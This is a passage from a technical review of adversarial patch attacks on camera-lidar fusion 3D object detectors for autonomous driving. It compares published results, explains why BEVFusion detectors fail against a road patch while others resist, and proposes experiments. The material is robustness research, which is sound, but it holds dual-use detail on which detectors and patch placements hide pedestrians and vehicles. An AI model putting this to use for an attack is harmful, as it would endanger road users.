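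These tests favoured the attacker in several ways. They used patches for every car, pedestrian and barrier in the street, whereas a real attacker would print them for one vehicle or a few. The objective for temporally universal patches also averages over all the frames of a scene, holding none out for testing, so these patches were tested only on frames used to optimise them.

However, the optimisation may have been short. Zhu and colleagues say they optimised the 3D patches in a similar way to their earlier flat patches, which received 20 steps per frame or three passes through the dataset. A detector that looks robust to a short optimisation may do much worse against a longer one. In their experiments with faint noise over the whole image, TransFusion fell from 67.2 to 61.4 mAP when they computed the noise in a single step, and to 28.3 when they used ten steps with the same limit on the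 noise's strength.

### Comparison with the lidar-only baseline

Beating a camera-only detector is a low standard for a patched fusion detector, because the lidar would give it a large advantage even if the images contributed nothing. A lidar-only detector is a stricter comparison. If the patched fusion detector does worse than that, the misleading images are more harmful than having no images.

Zhu and colleagues do not give lidar-only accuracy for the two fusion detectors. The closest published figures come from other tests or other versions of the detectors, so the baselines are estimates.

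On the nuScenes test set, Bai and colleagues found that adding images raised TransFusion's score by 3.4 points, from 65.5 to 68.9. Zhu and colleagues used the validation set, on which the full detector scores 67.2. If images add the same amount there, the lidar-only baseline is about 63.8. Liang and colleagues reached 64.9 with TransFusion's lidar branch in their own BEVFusion system. A baseline between 64 and 65.5 is therefore reasonable.

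The estimate for BEVFusion-MIT is less certain. The lidar-only accuracy of 57.6 corresponds to a fused accuracy of 66.4, but the model that Zhu and colleagues tested reaches 68.5. If fusion adds the same 8.8 points in both cases, the tested model's lidar-only baseline is 59.7. The true baseline might be higher, because better training could have improved the lidar branch more than the camera branch.

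Each baseline also comes from a separately trained network. The two fusion detectors trained for the same number of epochs with the same kinds of lidar augmentation, but only BEVFusion-MIT's training included resized, rotated and flipped camera images.

The table compares these estimates with the results for patches of 10% size, including the two kinds of flat patch. One uses a single pattern for each class, such as "car", resized to fit every object in the class. The other uses a new pattern for every object in each frame and camera view.

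| Condition | TransFusion | BEVFusion-MIT |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 67.2 | 68.5 |
| One pattern per class | 65.0 | 61.4 |
| One patch per object, same all scene | 58.9 | 49.1 |
| New patch per object, frame and view | 46.5 | 29.1 |
| Estimated lidar-only baseline | 64 to 65.5 | 58 to 60, perhaps higher |

Patches that stayed the same throughout a scene put TransFusion about five to seven points below its estimated baseline and BEVFusion-MIT at least eight points below. With 5% patches, TransFusion scored 61.9 and BEVFusion-MIT 54.9, both also below their baselines. Uncertainty in the baselines cannot explain these gaps, except perhaps for TransFusion with the smaller patch. Under this attack, a vehicle would on average have detected objects better with a lidar-only network.

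The same result holds for TransFusion on the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines mAP with measures of box accuracy. The scene-long 10% patches lowered its NDS from 70.9 to 66.4, a drop of 4.5 points, while Bai and colleagues found that images added only 1.5 points.

Using one pattern per class was much less harmful. TransFusion stayed within the range of its lidar-only baseline, so the patches did little more than cancel the benefit of the images. The comparison is unclear for BEVFusion-MIT, because its score of 61.4 is above the estimate but the estimate may be too low. The strict form of the redundancy view may therefore hold against a generic pattern that has to work on any car, at least with the amount of optimisation Zhu and colleagues used.

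Of the patches, those optimised separately for each frame did the most damage, but nobody could print a pattern that changes several times a second. They still show how far wrong image features can push the output. The ten-step noise did even more damage, lowering BEVFusion-MIT to 7.5 mAP although its lidar data were as good as in the clean test. Intact lidar data therefore do not guarantee a minimum accuracy for either network. In the patch tests, the damage was limited partly because the patches were small and had to keep working as the view changed.

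### Two results for TransFusion

TransFusion had the best results of the seven detectors that Zhu and colleagues tested, losing 12% of its mAP. But when Cheng and colleagues put an object patch on one vehicle, TransFusion had the largest fall of the six fusion detectors, losing 89% of its score for the target. Patch size does not explain the difference, since Cheng and colleagues' patch covered about a ninth of the vehicle's rear, close to the 10% in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

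Detection scores and average precision can show different amounts of damage partly because they measure different things. A detection score belongs to one box, whereas average precision depends on how all the boxes in a class rank against each other. Suppose four real cars have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the only false box has a score of 0.05. If a patch lowers the four real scores by 89%, they become 0.099, 0.088, 0.077 and 0.066. All four still rank above the false box, so average precision does not change. But a vehicle that discards boxes below 0.3 would now detect none of the cars.

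In practice, some false boxes would outrank the weakened real ones, and average precision would fall by an amount that depends on how many did. The example is extreme, but it shows that the mAP figures in Zhu and colleagues' tables might not reflect a large fall in confidence scores. A patched detector may therefore look safer in those tables than it would be in a vehicle with a fixed confidence threshold.

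mAP over a whole test set can understate the effect of an attack on a single object. If a patch makes the detector miss one car in a test set of 1,000 cars, recall for cars falls by only 0.1 percentage points. An attacker who wants a vehicle to miss the car directly ahead would count that as a success, but mAP would barely change.

The two groups also optimised for different things. Cheng and colleagues' objective for the object patch contained only the target's score. Zhu and colleagues raised the general training loss, which covers every object in the frame and includes errors in both boxes and scores. An attacker can raise such a loss without hiding any more objects. Many classification losses contain a term like $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. If a patch lowers $q$ from 0.1 to 0.001 for an object the detector already misses, this term rises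 from 2.3 to 6.9, but the list of detected objects stays the same. Some of Zhu and colleagues' optimisation may therefore have worsened outputs that were already wrong.

The studies also differed in how far away the objects were. The vehicle in Cheng and colleagues' clip was close ahead, whereas Zhu and colleagues included objects at all the distances in the dataset. A patch covers fewer pixels on a distant object, which leaves less room for an effective pattern. But distant objects may not have been harder to attack, because TransFusion depends more on images for them.

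These differences explain how both results can be correct, but they do not fully explain why the order of the detectors reversed. BEVFusion-MIT lost less than TransFusion when one vehicle had a patch and more when every object had one. One possibility is that patches on neighbouring objects add to each other's effect in BEVFusion-MIT, which spreads image features over a shared grid. Neither group ran the test that would settle the matter, which is to optimise a separate patch for each of many vehicles, using the per-target objective, and count how many fall below the threshold.

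The two results measure different risks to a passenger. The average over many objects shows how well the detector works on a street full of patches, while the single-target result shows whether an attacker can hide a chosen object. A detector with good average accuracy can still miss the car in front if an attacker targets that car.

### Other detectors and other sensor pairs

A comparison in 2D detection also favours fusion. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* reports tests of four networks built from YOLOv4, a common 2D detector, so they differed less from each other than TransFusion and BEVFusion-MIT do. One network received only camera images and another only lidar depth information. An "early fusion" network received both as channels of a single input image. A "late fusion" network processed them in separate backbones and then joined the features, which makes it a form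 of feature-level fusion in the terms used above. The researchers trained all four from scratch because pretraining on ordinary photographs might have biased them towards the camera.

On clean data from Waymo, another driving dataset, early fusion scored 0.361 mAP, late fusion 0.350, the camera-only network 0.322 and the lidar-only network 0.238. When an attack altered only the camera image, both fusion networks remained more accurate than the camera-only one. Early fusion resisted the attack considerably better than late fusion when every pixel could be changed, but the two were almost equally robust when the attack was limited to pixels inside the cars' bounding boxes, which is closer to an object patch.

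This supports the modest form of the redundancy view. Because the networks shared one basic design, the advantage of fusion is unlikely to have come from an unrelated difference between them. But the attacks made only limited changes to existing colours, whereas a printed patch can replace the colours entirely. The test set was also small, at 202 frames.

Jin, Lu and colleagues (2024) took up the same question for 3D detection in *Unity is Strength?*, which tests seven fusion detectors and five single-sensor detectors against six kinds of attack on the camera and five on the lidar. All the attacks simulate physical interference with the sensors. The benchmark covers a wider range of attacks than the patch studies, but a detector that resists sensor interference may not resist a pattern optimised against its particular network.

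How much an intact second sensor can help depends on what it can detect without the camera. Automotive radar measures distance and speed well but returns far fewer points than lidar. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* blurs nuScenes front-camera images or simulates an extra lens in front of the camera, and leaves the radar data unchanged. These distortions required no knowledge of the networks, and none was an optimised patch.

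Applying the strongest Gaussian blur to the front camera, one of six, lowered the mAP of two camera–radar object detectors by about a quarter, from 0.363 to 0.272 for RADIANT and from 0.473 to 0.353 for CRN. RADIANT's mAP also fell to about 0.27 under almost all the other strong distortions, which suggests that the front camera's images had become useless and that the radar did not make up for them. Deleting 70% of the radar points lowered each detector's mAP by less than 3%.

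TransFusion, which pairs its camera with lidar, lost only 1.7 points when zoom blur affected its camera images. The comparison with the camera–radar detectors is rough because the kinds and strengths of blur differ, but the difference is large. It probably comes from both the design of the camera–radar detectors and the sparse radar data. According to the camera–radar study, such detectors commonly propose objects from the camera image first and keep only the radar points that match a proposal, which gives them the same weakness as Frustum PointNet.

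## Which fusion designs resisted, and why

With a patch on every object, both BEVFusion-MIT and TransFusion lost accuracy, though by different amounts. The fusion designs differed much more in their response to a background patch on the road. Cheng and colleagues found that this patch reduced the mAP of the two BEVFusion detectors by 38% and 57%, while the four other fusion detectors lost almost nothing.

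Published studies attribute the difference in resistance to the image backbone, the BEV features, or the source of the queries that the detection head uses to predict objects. The backbone explanation has the most direct experimental support, though only from heatmaps. The query-source explanation fits the results just as well.

### A patch in front of a waiting car

Cheng and colleagues chose a nuScenes clip in which the recording car waits at a traffic light. They used the first 245 frames to make the patch and the other 245 to test it. The patch measured 2 metres by 2.5 metres and lay on the road 7 metres ahead. Because the car stood still, the patch stayed in one place in the front camera's image while traffic and pedestrians moved around it. They optimised the patch to lower the scores of all detected objects, so it had to work on any that passed.

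A patch on the road looks small in the image because the camera views it at a shallow angle. A point on flat road at distance $z$ appears $fg/z$ pixels below the horizon, where $g$ is the camera's height and $f$ its focal length in pixels. The nuScenes front camera sits roughly 1.5 metres above the road and has a field of view of roughly 70 degrees, which corresponds to an $f$ of about 1,140 pixels. If the patch's longer side points away from the car, its near edge appears about 298 pixels below the horizon and its far edge about 208. The patch then covers about 2% of the front camera's image and does not appear in the other five cameras' images.

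| Detector | mAP, no patch | mAP, with patch | Change | Pedestrian AP, no patch | Pedestrian AP, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | −57% | 0.990 | 0.242 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | −38% | 0.989 | 0.337 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0% | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0% | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | +1% | 0.982 | 0.982 |
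| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | −1% | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519 | 0.514 | −1% | 0.650 | 0.605 |

Both BEVFusion detectors lost accuracy in all seven object classes. BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, kept nearly all of its accuracy, although it lost 7% on pedestrians. Lidar alone therefore can't explain resistance to this patch.

A fusion detector that resists a background patch can still be vulnerable to a patch on an object. The four fusion detectors that withstood the road patch lost between 76% and 89% of their score for the vehicle with a patch on its rear. TransFusion lost nothing to the road patch but lost more than any other fusion detector to the rear patch. The four designs are still useful because they restrict where an attacker can put a patch, and a road patch needs no access to the target and can hide many objects at once.

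The result also depends on the position of the patch. Cheng and colleagues tested a larger patch, 3 metres by 5 metres, against BEVFusion-PKU at different distances. It lowered mAP by 59% at 9 metres, 9% at 9.5 metres and 0.3% at 10 metres, so a test at 10 metres alone would have made the detector look resistant. They suggest that the patch became too small in the image, but by the geometry above it shrinks by only about 15% between 9 and 9.5 metres, so such an abrupt drop in its effect is surprising.

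Rotating the larger patch also gave erratic results. The fall in mAP varied between 48% and 70% over seven angles, and the fall for motor vehicles was 84% with no rotation but 1% at five degrees. With that much variation in one scene, the gap between the two BEVFusion detectors is weak evidence of which is safer. The difference between them and the other detectors is much larger, but it also comes from only one junction and one patch position.

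### How the sensitivity map works

Before making any printable patch, Cheng and colleagues mapped the image areas where an attacker's changes could lower a detector's scores. They call a detector object-sensitive if these areas lie mainly on objects, and globally sensitive if they spread across the image. Ordinary attention heatmaps were unsuitable because a detector's attention is normally on objects even when a pattern on the road can disrupt it.

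The method optimises two things together. One is a perturbation $p$, a full set of replacement colours for the camera images. The other is a mask $M$, which determines how strongly the replacement shows at each pixel. They combine with the clean pictures by the same formula as a printed patch and its mask, and the detector receives the result $x'$ with the true lidar data $l$. Unlike the mask of a printed patch, this one can take any value between 0 and 1. The method computes it from a coarser grid of free parameters $m$:

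$$M_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\left(\gamma\, m_{\lfloor i/s \rfloor, \lfloor j/s \rfloor}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The constant $s$ sets the size of the blocks that share a value, normally 2 × 2 pixels, and $\gamma$ controls how fast the mask changes. The optimisation then minimises

$$\mathrm{MSE}\big(f_s(x', l), 0\big) + \lambda\, \mathrm{MSE}(M, 0)$$

The first term is small when the detection scores are low, and the second is small when the mask is mostly closed. With $\lambda = 1$, the mask opens only where doing so lowers the first term more than it raises the second. After 2,000 iterations, the bright parts of the mask mark the sensitive areas.

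An invented example shows what the brightness measures. Suppose objects cover 10% of the picture. Replacing all their pixels would lower the first term by 0.12, and replacing the entire background would lower it by 0.18. If both effects grow in proportion to the mask values $M_o$ on objects and $M_b$ on the background, the total changes by

$$-0.12\,M_o + 0.1\,M_o^2 - 0.18\,M_b + 0.9\,M_b^2$$

This is lowest at $M_o = 0.6$ and $M_b = 0.1$, so the objects are six times as bright as the background, although the background as a whole affects the scores more. Brightness measures effect per unit of area, which is what matters to an attacker who can cover only a small part of the view.

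To classify a detector, Cheng and colleagues compared the average mask value inside and outside the boxes of the objects it had found in the clean pictures. With $A^x$ equal to 1 inside those boxes and 0 elsewhere, a detector is object-sensitive if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\sum M^x \odot A^x}{\sum A^x}\right] > 3\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\sum M^x \odot (1-A^x)}{\sum (1-A^x)}\right]$$

where the averages cover ten scenes. The detector in the example, with a ratio of 6, would count as object-sensitive. The threshold of 3 is a choice, and a detector just below it may behave much like one just above it. Cheng and colleagues give the classes and some of the maps, but not the ratios.

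The two BEVFusion detectors were classified as globally sensitive and the other five as object-sensitive, which exactly matches the results of the road patch. The maps of two detectors were also checked with patches of 50 × 50 pixels in a single frame. A patch on the road had no significant effect on DeepInteraction but made BEVFusion-PKU miss nearby objects. A patch on pedestrians affected mainly those pedestrians in DeepInteraction, but in BEVFusion-PKU it also affected other objects around them. Coarser masks, with blocks of up to 16 × 16 pixels, led to the same two patterns.

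This seems to contradict the object-patch experiment, in which BEVFusion-PKU's accuracy on other objects did not fall. The results probably differ because the small patches were optimised to lower the scores of every object in the frame, while the object patch was optimised to lower only the target's. Global sensitivity means that a patch can affect distant objects if it is optimised to do so, but other patches may not.

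The maps agree with the patch results but don't explain them. Both come from optimising colours against the same trained networks, so they measure the same property.

### The image backbone

Cheng and colleagues looked for a design feature that the two vulnerable detectors share, and found that both use a Swin Transformer as the image backbone. They list convolutional ResNets as the backbones of TransFusion, DeepInteraction, UVTR and BEVFormer, and leave PointAugmenting out of the comparison.

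Their explanation is that ResNet works mostly with local detail, because each of its convolutions usually combines only a 3 × 3 block of neighbouring positions, while Swin's attention layers combine information from larger areas. A pattern on the road could therefore change the features that Swin computes for a pedestrian several metres away without changing any pixel on the pedestrian.

ResNet and Swin differ in degree in how strongly distant pixels can affect their features. A deep ResNet repeatedly shrinks its feature grid, so its last layers can respond to pixels hundreds of positions away. Swin computes attention within small windows and shifts the windows between layers. The explanation holds only if distant pixels have much more influence in a trained Swin than in a trained ResNet, which cannot be established from the architectures alone.

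To test the effect of the image backbone, Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with ResNet-50 instead of Swin and computed a new sensitivity map. The sensitive areas became more concentrated on objects. The retrained network kept the shared BEV grid and fused features, so neither seems sufficient to spread sensitivity over the whole image. This is the only published experiment on the road-patch result that changes one part of a fusion detector and keeps the rest fixed, so it is better evidence than any comparison between finished detectors.

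However, Cheng and colleagues compared only heatmaps. They do not report a road patch attack on the retrained detector, so it's unknown how far its mAP would fall, if at all. They also don't give its clean accuracy or its ratio of mask values. A heatmap can shift towards objects while the road stays sensitive enough for an attack. The ResNet version may also rely less on its images, which would have to show up in its clean accuracy.

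The opposite replacement, putting Swin into a resistant detector, would be just as informative. If the backbone is decisive, the detector should become vulnerable to the road patch. This test might not require a new network, because DeepInteraction already exists in a ResNet-50 version and a larger Swin version. The two versions may differ in other ways, but if the Swin version resisted the road patch, that would be strong evidence against the backbone explanation.

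### Features in a bird's-eye view

Zhu and colleagues trace the weakness to a later stage of the network. They compared BEVFormer with DETR3D, a camera-only detector that uses the same ResNet-101 backbone but has no BEV grid and looks up image features directly for each candidate object. BEVFormer kept less of its accuracy than DETR3D under optimised noise that changed pixel values by at most one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

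They then measured how much the noise had changed each backbone's features in 200 samples. The normalised mean squared error, which expresses the change relative to the size of the features, was 4.80 for BEVFormer and 4.75 for DETR3D. This gap is small compared with the standard deviations across samples, which were about 0.27 and 0.29. Since the noise disturbed both backbones about equally, they concluded that BEVFormer's extra weakness must arise later, when it builds the BEV grid.

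In the BEV map that the study examined, the attack produced strong activations in empty space, and the detector reported many false objects there. The study attributes this to redundancy in the BEV grid, which covers all the space around the vehicle. Most of that space is empty, and each empty cell gives an attacker another feature to corrupt.

This explanation does not fit the road patch results well. BEVFormer has a BEV grid, yet its mAP fell by only 1%. UVTR's voxel grid also covers the empty space around the vehicle, and its mAP rose slightly. The two attacks also had different aims, since Zhu and colleagues increased a training loss that rises with false boxes as well as missed objects. Even if an attacker can easily create phantom objects on a grid, real objects may not disappear from it easily.

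Zhu and colleagues also found the reverse for fixed patterns. When each object kept the same patch through a scene, BEVFormer was more accurate than DETR3D, with 18.8 mAP against 16.3 for patches of 5% size. They attribute this to BEVFormer's use of earlier frames. A version they rebuilt without that history scored 30.3 on the nuScenes Detection Score under the same attack, compared with 35.0 for the normal version. A road patch is also a fixed pattern, so history may have helped BEVFormer withstand it. BEVFormer is therefore an imperfect counterexample to the redundancy explanation, but UVTR still counts against that explanation.

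Other studies of camera-only detectors disagree about whether BEV features are a weakness. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that detectors with BEV features were no more robust than others against attacks on an object's class, but tended to be more robust against attacks on its position. *SABER* (2025), a paper on adversarial objects, summarises earlier studies as finding that BEV features and multiple frames generally improve robustness to patches and pixel noise. The effect of a BEV grid evidently depends on the attack and on the rest of the detector.

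Xie and colleagues also found that accurate depth estimates made camera-only detectors more robust, and that detectors without a depth estimate could be even more robust. Depth prediction may help explain the results for the two BEVFusion detectors, since a road patch might distort their depth estimates. But UVTR's camera branch also predicts depth, so this cannot be the whole explanation either.

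### Where the queries come from

A transformer detection head can detect an object only if one of its queries leads to that object. Cheng and colleagues describe three ways of producing the queries. Both BEVFusion detectors compute them from the fused BEV features. TransFusion and DeepInteraction take them from lidar features, at positions they choose using fused features. UVTR uses learned queries, which are the same for every frame.

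When a detector picks its queries from a fused heatmap, a road patch that flattens a pedestrian's peak in that heatmap prevents the detector from creating a query for the pedestrian, so the later layers have nothing to refine. TransFusion averages the fused heatmap with a lidar-only one, so a lidar peak of 0.8 would leave an average of 0.4 even if the patch reduced the fused value to zero, and that may still be high enough to select the pedestrian. In UVTR, the patch can't remove a query because the queries don't depend on the camera image.

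Zhu and colleagues use a similar argument to explain a trade-off they found between BEVFusion-MIT and TransFusion. BEVFusion-MIT was less robust than TransFusion when they disturbed only the images, but more robust when they disturbed only the lidar points. They point out that BEVFusion-MIT forms its object proposals from both sensors, while TransFusion depends on lidar at that stage. (They describe TransFusion's proposals as using lidar only, which leaves out the smaller contribution of images.)

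UVTR withstood the road patch without lidar-led queries, so a detector doesn't need them to resist this attack. UVTR doesn't use queries from fused features either, so its result can't rule out that such queries make a detector vulnerable. The only detectors in the comparison with queries from fused features are the two BEVFusion detectors, which were also the only ones to fail.

A newer experiment counts somewhat against the query explanation. When Cui and colleagues recoloured a traffic cone to hide it from BEVFusion-MIT, they directly minimised the cone's response in the heatmap from which the detector picks its candidates. For DeepInteraction, they minimised the score of the proposal associated with the cone. BEVFusion-MIT kept most of its score while DeepInteraction's collapsed, the opposite of what we would expect if a fused heatmap were an especially easy target. But hiding an object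 by changing its own colours is a different task from hiding its neighbours, and the limits on the cone's colours may have protected BEVFusion-MIT.

A researcher could test this explanation without retraining the detector. The detector would process the patched image but take its query positions from the clean version of the same frame. If the detector then found the missing pedestrians, the patch must have removed them at the query stage. If they were still missing, the patch must also have corrupted the features that the later layers use.

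### Where the explanations overlap

The table sets the three factors beside the outcome of the road-patch test.

| Detector | Withstood the road patch? | Image backbone | Image features spread over a shared spatial grid? | Source of the queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | No | Swin | Yes, BEV | Fused features |
| BEVFusion-MIT | No | Swin | Yes, BEV | Fused features |
| TransFusion | Yes | Convolutional | Only to help choose candidates | Mainly lidar |
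| DeepInteraction | Yes | ResNet | No, separate image map | Mainly lidar |
| UVTR | Yes | ResNet | Yes, voxels | Learned |
| PointAugmenting | Yes | Not listed | No, attached to lidar points | Not listed |
| BEVFormer | Yes | ResNet | Yes, BEV (no lidar) | Learned |

The grid is the only factor that does not match the outcome, because UVTR and BEVFormer both have one and resisted. Swin and fused queries appear together in the same two detectors and in no others, so the results cannot separate their effects, and either may have had no effect. The two vulnerable detectors also share most of their basic design, so they count as little more than one observation.

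PointAugmenting may have resisted for a reason of its own, since it uses image features only where lidar points project and so ignores most of the image. *BadFusion* (2024) describes the same effect for backdoor attacks, in which an attacker tampers with the training data so that the network later reacts to a trigger pattern. In detectors that attach image features to lidar points, ordinary triggers became sparse and inconsistent and stopped working. A trigger that accounted for the lidar projection worked, and shrank the predicted boxes of vehicles. Sparse sampling may therefore protect a detector only until an attacker takes it into account. It did not protect PointAugmenting from the object patch, which covered the area where the target's lidar points lay.

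Training is another possible cause, since BEVFusion-MIT's training updated the image backbone and augmented the images, while TransFusion's did neither. It is unknown how much these choices matter for the road patch, but training can matter more than architecture. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* reports that early fusion in 2D detectors was more robust than late fusion after ordinary training, but that the difference disappeared when the detectors were also trained on attacked examples.

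General dependence on the camera only partly explains which detectors resisted the patches. It could explain BEVFusion-MIT's result, since that detector gains the most from images. But BEVFusion-PKU gains less from images than TransFusion or UVTR, and it lost more performance to the road patch than any other detector.

Newer tests have not separated these factors. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on autonomous-vehicle perception and found few that examined sensor fusion. Cui and colleagues' experiments are among the most recent, but the three detectors they tested, BEVFusion-MIT, DeepInteraction and BEVFormer, all date from 2022. Apparently nobody has published a road-patch test on a newer fusion detector.

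### An experiment that would separate them

Varying both the backbone and the query source within one detector would separate their effects. BEVFusion-MIT is the natural choice because half of the work has already been done. Training it with each of the two backbones, and with queries from either the fused heatmap or a lidar-only heatmap, would give four versions with the same BEV grid.

| | Queries from fused features | Queries from lidar alone |
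|---|---|---|
| Swin | mAP fell by 38% | Not tested |
| ResNet-50 | Only a sensitivity map | Not tested |

If the backbone causes the vulnerability, both Swin versions should lose much more accuracy than both ResNet versions. If the query source causes it, the two versions with fused queries should lose more than the two with lidar queries. If the attack needs both a Swin backbone and fused queries, only the original detector should fail badly. If the BEV grid is enough by itself, all four should fail.

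Let $D_{SF}$ be the fall for Swin with fused queries, $D_{RL}$ the fall for ResNet with lidar queries, and so on. The average effect of the backbone is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(D_{SF} - D_{RF}) + (D_{SL} - D_{RL})\right]$$

and that of the query source is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(D_{SF} - D_{SL}) + (D_{RF} - D_{RL})\right]$$

If the two differences inside a bracket are far apart, the factors depend on each other, and the averages would be misleading.

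The four networks would need the same image size and training schedule, and similar clean accuracy, since a detector that ignores its camera would look robust simply because it doesn't use the images the patch alters. Each would need its own patch, because reusing one made for the Swin version would test whether the attack transfers. The tests would also need to cover several junctions and distances, because the effect on BEVFusion-PKU disappeared abruptly between 9 and 9.5 metres. Testing an object patch on each version would show whether a design that resists the road patch is more vulnerable to a patch on the object itself.

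The two versions with lidar queries would need training, but the two with fused queries are already trained. Cheng and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 version and report that making one patch takes about three hours on a single graphics processor. Testing a road patch against that version alone would show whether changing the backbone protects the detector or only changes its map.

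## Whether patches hide objects or move their boxes

The road patch lowered the mAP of both BEVFusion detectors, but the drop alone doesn't show whether boxes vanished or moved, because either error lowers mAP. If the box for the car ahead vanishes, the vehicle has no detected object to brake for. If the box is placed a lane too far to the left, the vehicle may steer into the real car.

A missed object has no box above the detection threshold near it. A displaced box still belongs to a real object but has the wrong position, size or heading. An invented object is a box where there is nothing. These categories depend on how far a box can be from an object and still count as belonging to it. With a limit of 2 metres, a box 3 metres from its car counts as one missed car and one invented car.

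Published scores suggest that patches mostly make fusion detectors miss objects, and that the boxes of objects still detected stay roughly where they were. The evidence is indirect because the patches were not designed to move boxes.

### What the attackers optimised for

Cheng and colleagues pushed detection scores towards zero, and their objective contains no term for position. Moving a confident box 3 metres sideways would therefore have gained nothing, whereas lowering its score to 0.05 would have been a near-perfect success even if the box stayed in place. Their results are little evidence of how hard it is to move a box.

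Zhu and colleagues raised the detector's whole training loss. Such losses generally have the form

$$L = L_{\mathrm{class}} + \lambda L_{\mathrm{box}}$$

where the first term penalises wrong classes and scores, the second penalises wrong box geometry, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. An attacker who raises the sum can do so through either term, and the optimisation tends to favour whichever rises faster. If the boxes hardly move, they may be hard to move, or hiding the objects may simply have been easier.

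Other attacks on fusion also concentrate on hiding objects. In *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) put an adversarial object on a car's roof that changed both the camera image and the lidar data. The car escaped detection more than half the time.

### Box quality from published scores

Unlike mAP alone, the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) contains separate information about displacement. With $E_1$ to $E_5$ for its five measures of box error, the definition by Caesar and colleagues is

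$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\left[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{k=1}^{5}\bigl(1 - \min(1, E_k)\bigr)\right]$$

The errors cover position (in metres on the ground plane), size, heading (in radians), velocity (in metres per second) and attributes, such as whether a car is parked or moving. They apply only to matched boxes, meaning those whose centres lie within 2 metres of a real object's centre. An error above 1 counts as 1.

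Multiplying by two and subtracting mAP isolates the box errors:

$$Q = 2\,\text{NDS} - \text{mAP} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\bigl(1 - \min(1, E_k)\bigr)$$

$Q$ is the mean quality of the matched boxes, from 0 to 1. On clean images, BEVFusion-MIT has an mAP of 0.685 and an NDS of 0.714, so its $Q$ is $2 \times 0.714 - 0.685 = 0.743$. When every object has a 10% patch that stays the same throughout the scene, mAP falls to 0.491 and NDS to 0.607, so $Q$ is 0.723. The table gives the same calculation for three of Zhu and colleagues' attacks.

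| Attack | Detector | Share of mAP lost | $Q$, no attack | $Q$, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 10% patch all scene | BEVFusion-MIT | 28% | 0.743 | 0.723 |
| | TransFusion | 12% | 0.746 | 0.739 |
| | BEVFormer (camera only) | 68% | 0.588 | 0.463 |
| New 10% patch each frame, overlap objects | BEVFusion-MIT | 49% | 0.745 | 0.721 |
| | TransFusion | 13% | 0.752 | 0.749 |
| | BEVFormer (camera only) | 94% | 0.610 | 0.174 |
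| Ten-step noise over the whole image | BEVFusion-MIT | 89% | 0.743 | 0.647 |
| | TransFusion | 58% | 0.746 | 0.743 |
| | BEVFormer (camera only) | over 99% | 0.588 | 0.070 |

Under the patches, the fusion detectors' matched boxes barely worsened on average, even when BEVFusion-MIT lost half its mAP. Under noise, TransFusion lost 58% of its mAP while its $Q$ fell by only 0.003. BEVFusion-MIT's boxes did worsen under the noise, but an attacker could not print that noise.

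Position makes up one fifth of $Q$, so an extra 10 centimetres of mean position error lowers $Q$ by 0.02, which is BEVFusion-MIT's total drop under the scene-long patches. Unless one of its other errors improved, its matched boxes moved at most about 10 centimetres farther from the true centres on average. The same limit for TransFusion is about 4 centimetres.

### What the average can hide

The mean shift in box position can be small even if a few boxes move dangerously far. If a patch moved 5% of the boxes 1.5 metres away from their true centres and didn't affect the rest, the mean position error would rise by 7.5 centimetres and $Q$ would fall by 0.015. BEVFusion-MIT's result does not rule this out, and a 1.5-metre shift can be enough to place a car from the next lane partly in the ego vehicle's lane.

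The mean position error is also computed over different sets of matched boxes with and without the patch. Suppose three boxes have errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 1 metre, a mean of 0.5. If a patch hides the third object and moves the other two boxes 0.2 metres farther from their true positions, the mean falls to 0.45, even though both remaining boxes are less accurate. If patches mostly hide objects whose boxes were already inaccurate, the mean error could therefore fail to show that the other boxes moved.

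The 2-metre limit causes another problem, because a box that moves beyond it drops out of $Q$. Reporting average precision separately at each of the four distance thresholds used for mAP would help. A vanished box counts as a miss at all four, whereas a box 3 metres off still counts as correct at 4 metres. If patches mainly moved boxes, average precision would fall much less at 4 metres than at 0.5. Researchers could calculate this from the detections they already have.

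BEVFormer's large fall in $Q$ is not clear evidence of displacement either. Under the nuScenes rules, a class whose recall stays below 10% receives an error of 1 on every measure. BEVFormer lost most of its objects, so some classes may have fallen below that limit, and their missing objects would then lower $Q$ as if their boxes were inaccurate.

### Attacks aimed at position

Testing displacement properly requires an attack that aims at it. Xie and colleagues, who published their study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024, ran such attacks on camera-only detectors. For $N$ objects with true positions $p_i$, headings $\theta_i$ and velocities $v_i$, and predictions marked with a hat, they raised

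$$L_{\mathrm{loc}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl(\lVert\hat{p}_i - p_i\rVert_1 + \lVert\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_i\rVert_1 + \lVert\hat{v}_i - v_i\rVert_1\Bigr)$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences. For comparison, they ran attacks that tried only to make the detector predict the wrong class. In both cases they placed a patch at the centre of each object, scaled it to the object's size in the image, and averaged the results over several patch sizes. The table adds $Q$, calculated from their scores. FCOS3D and DETR3D have no BEV grid, while the other two detectors do.

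| Detector | mAP, class attack | mAP, position attack | $Q$, class attack | $Q$, position attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.075 | 0.182 | 0.329 | 0.254 |
| BEVFormer | 0.077 | 0.156 | 0.261 | 0.226 |
| BEVDepth | 0.058 | 0.141 | 0.203 | 0.209 |
| FCOS3D | 0.054 | 0.080 | 0.191 | 0.179 |

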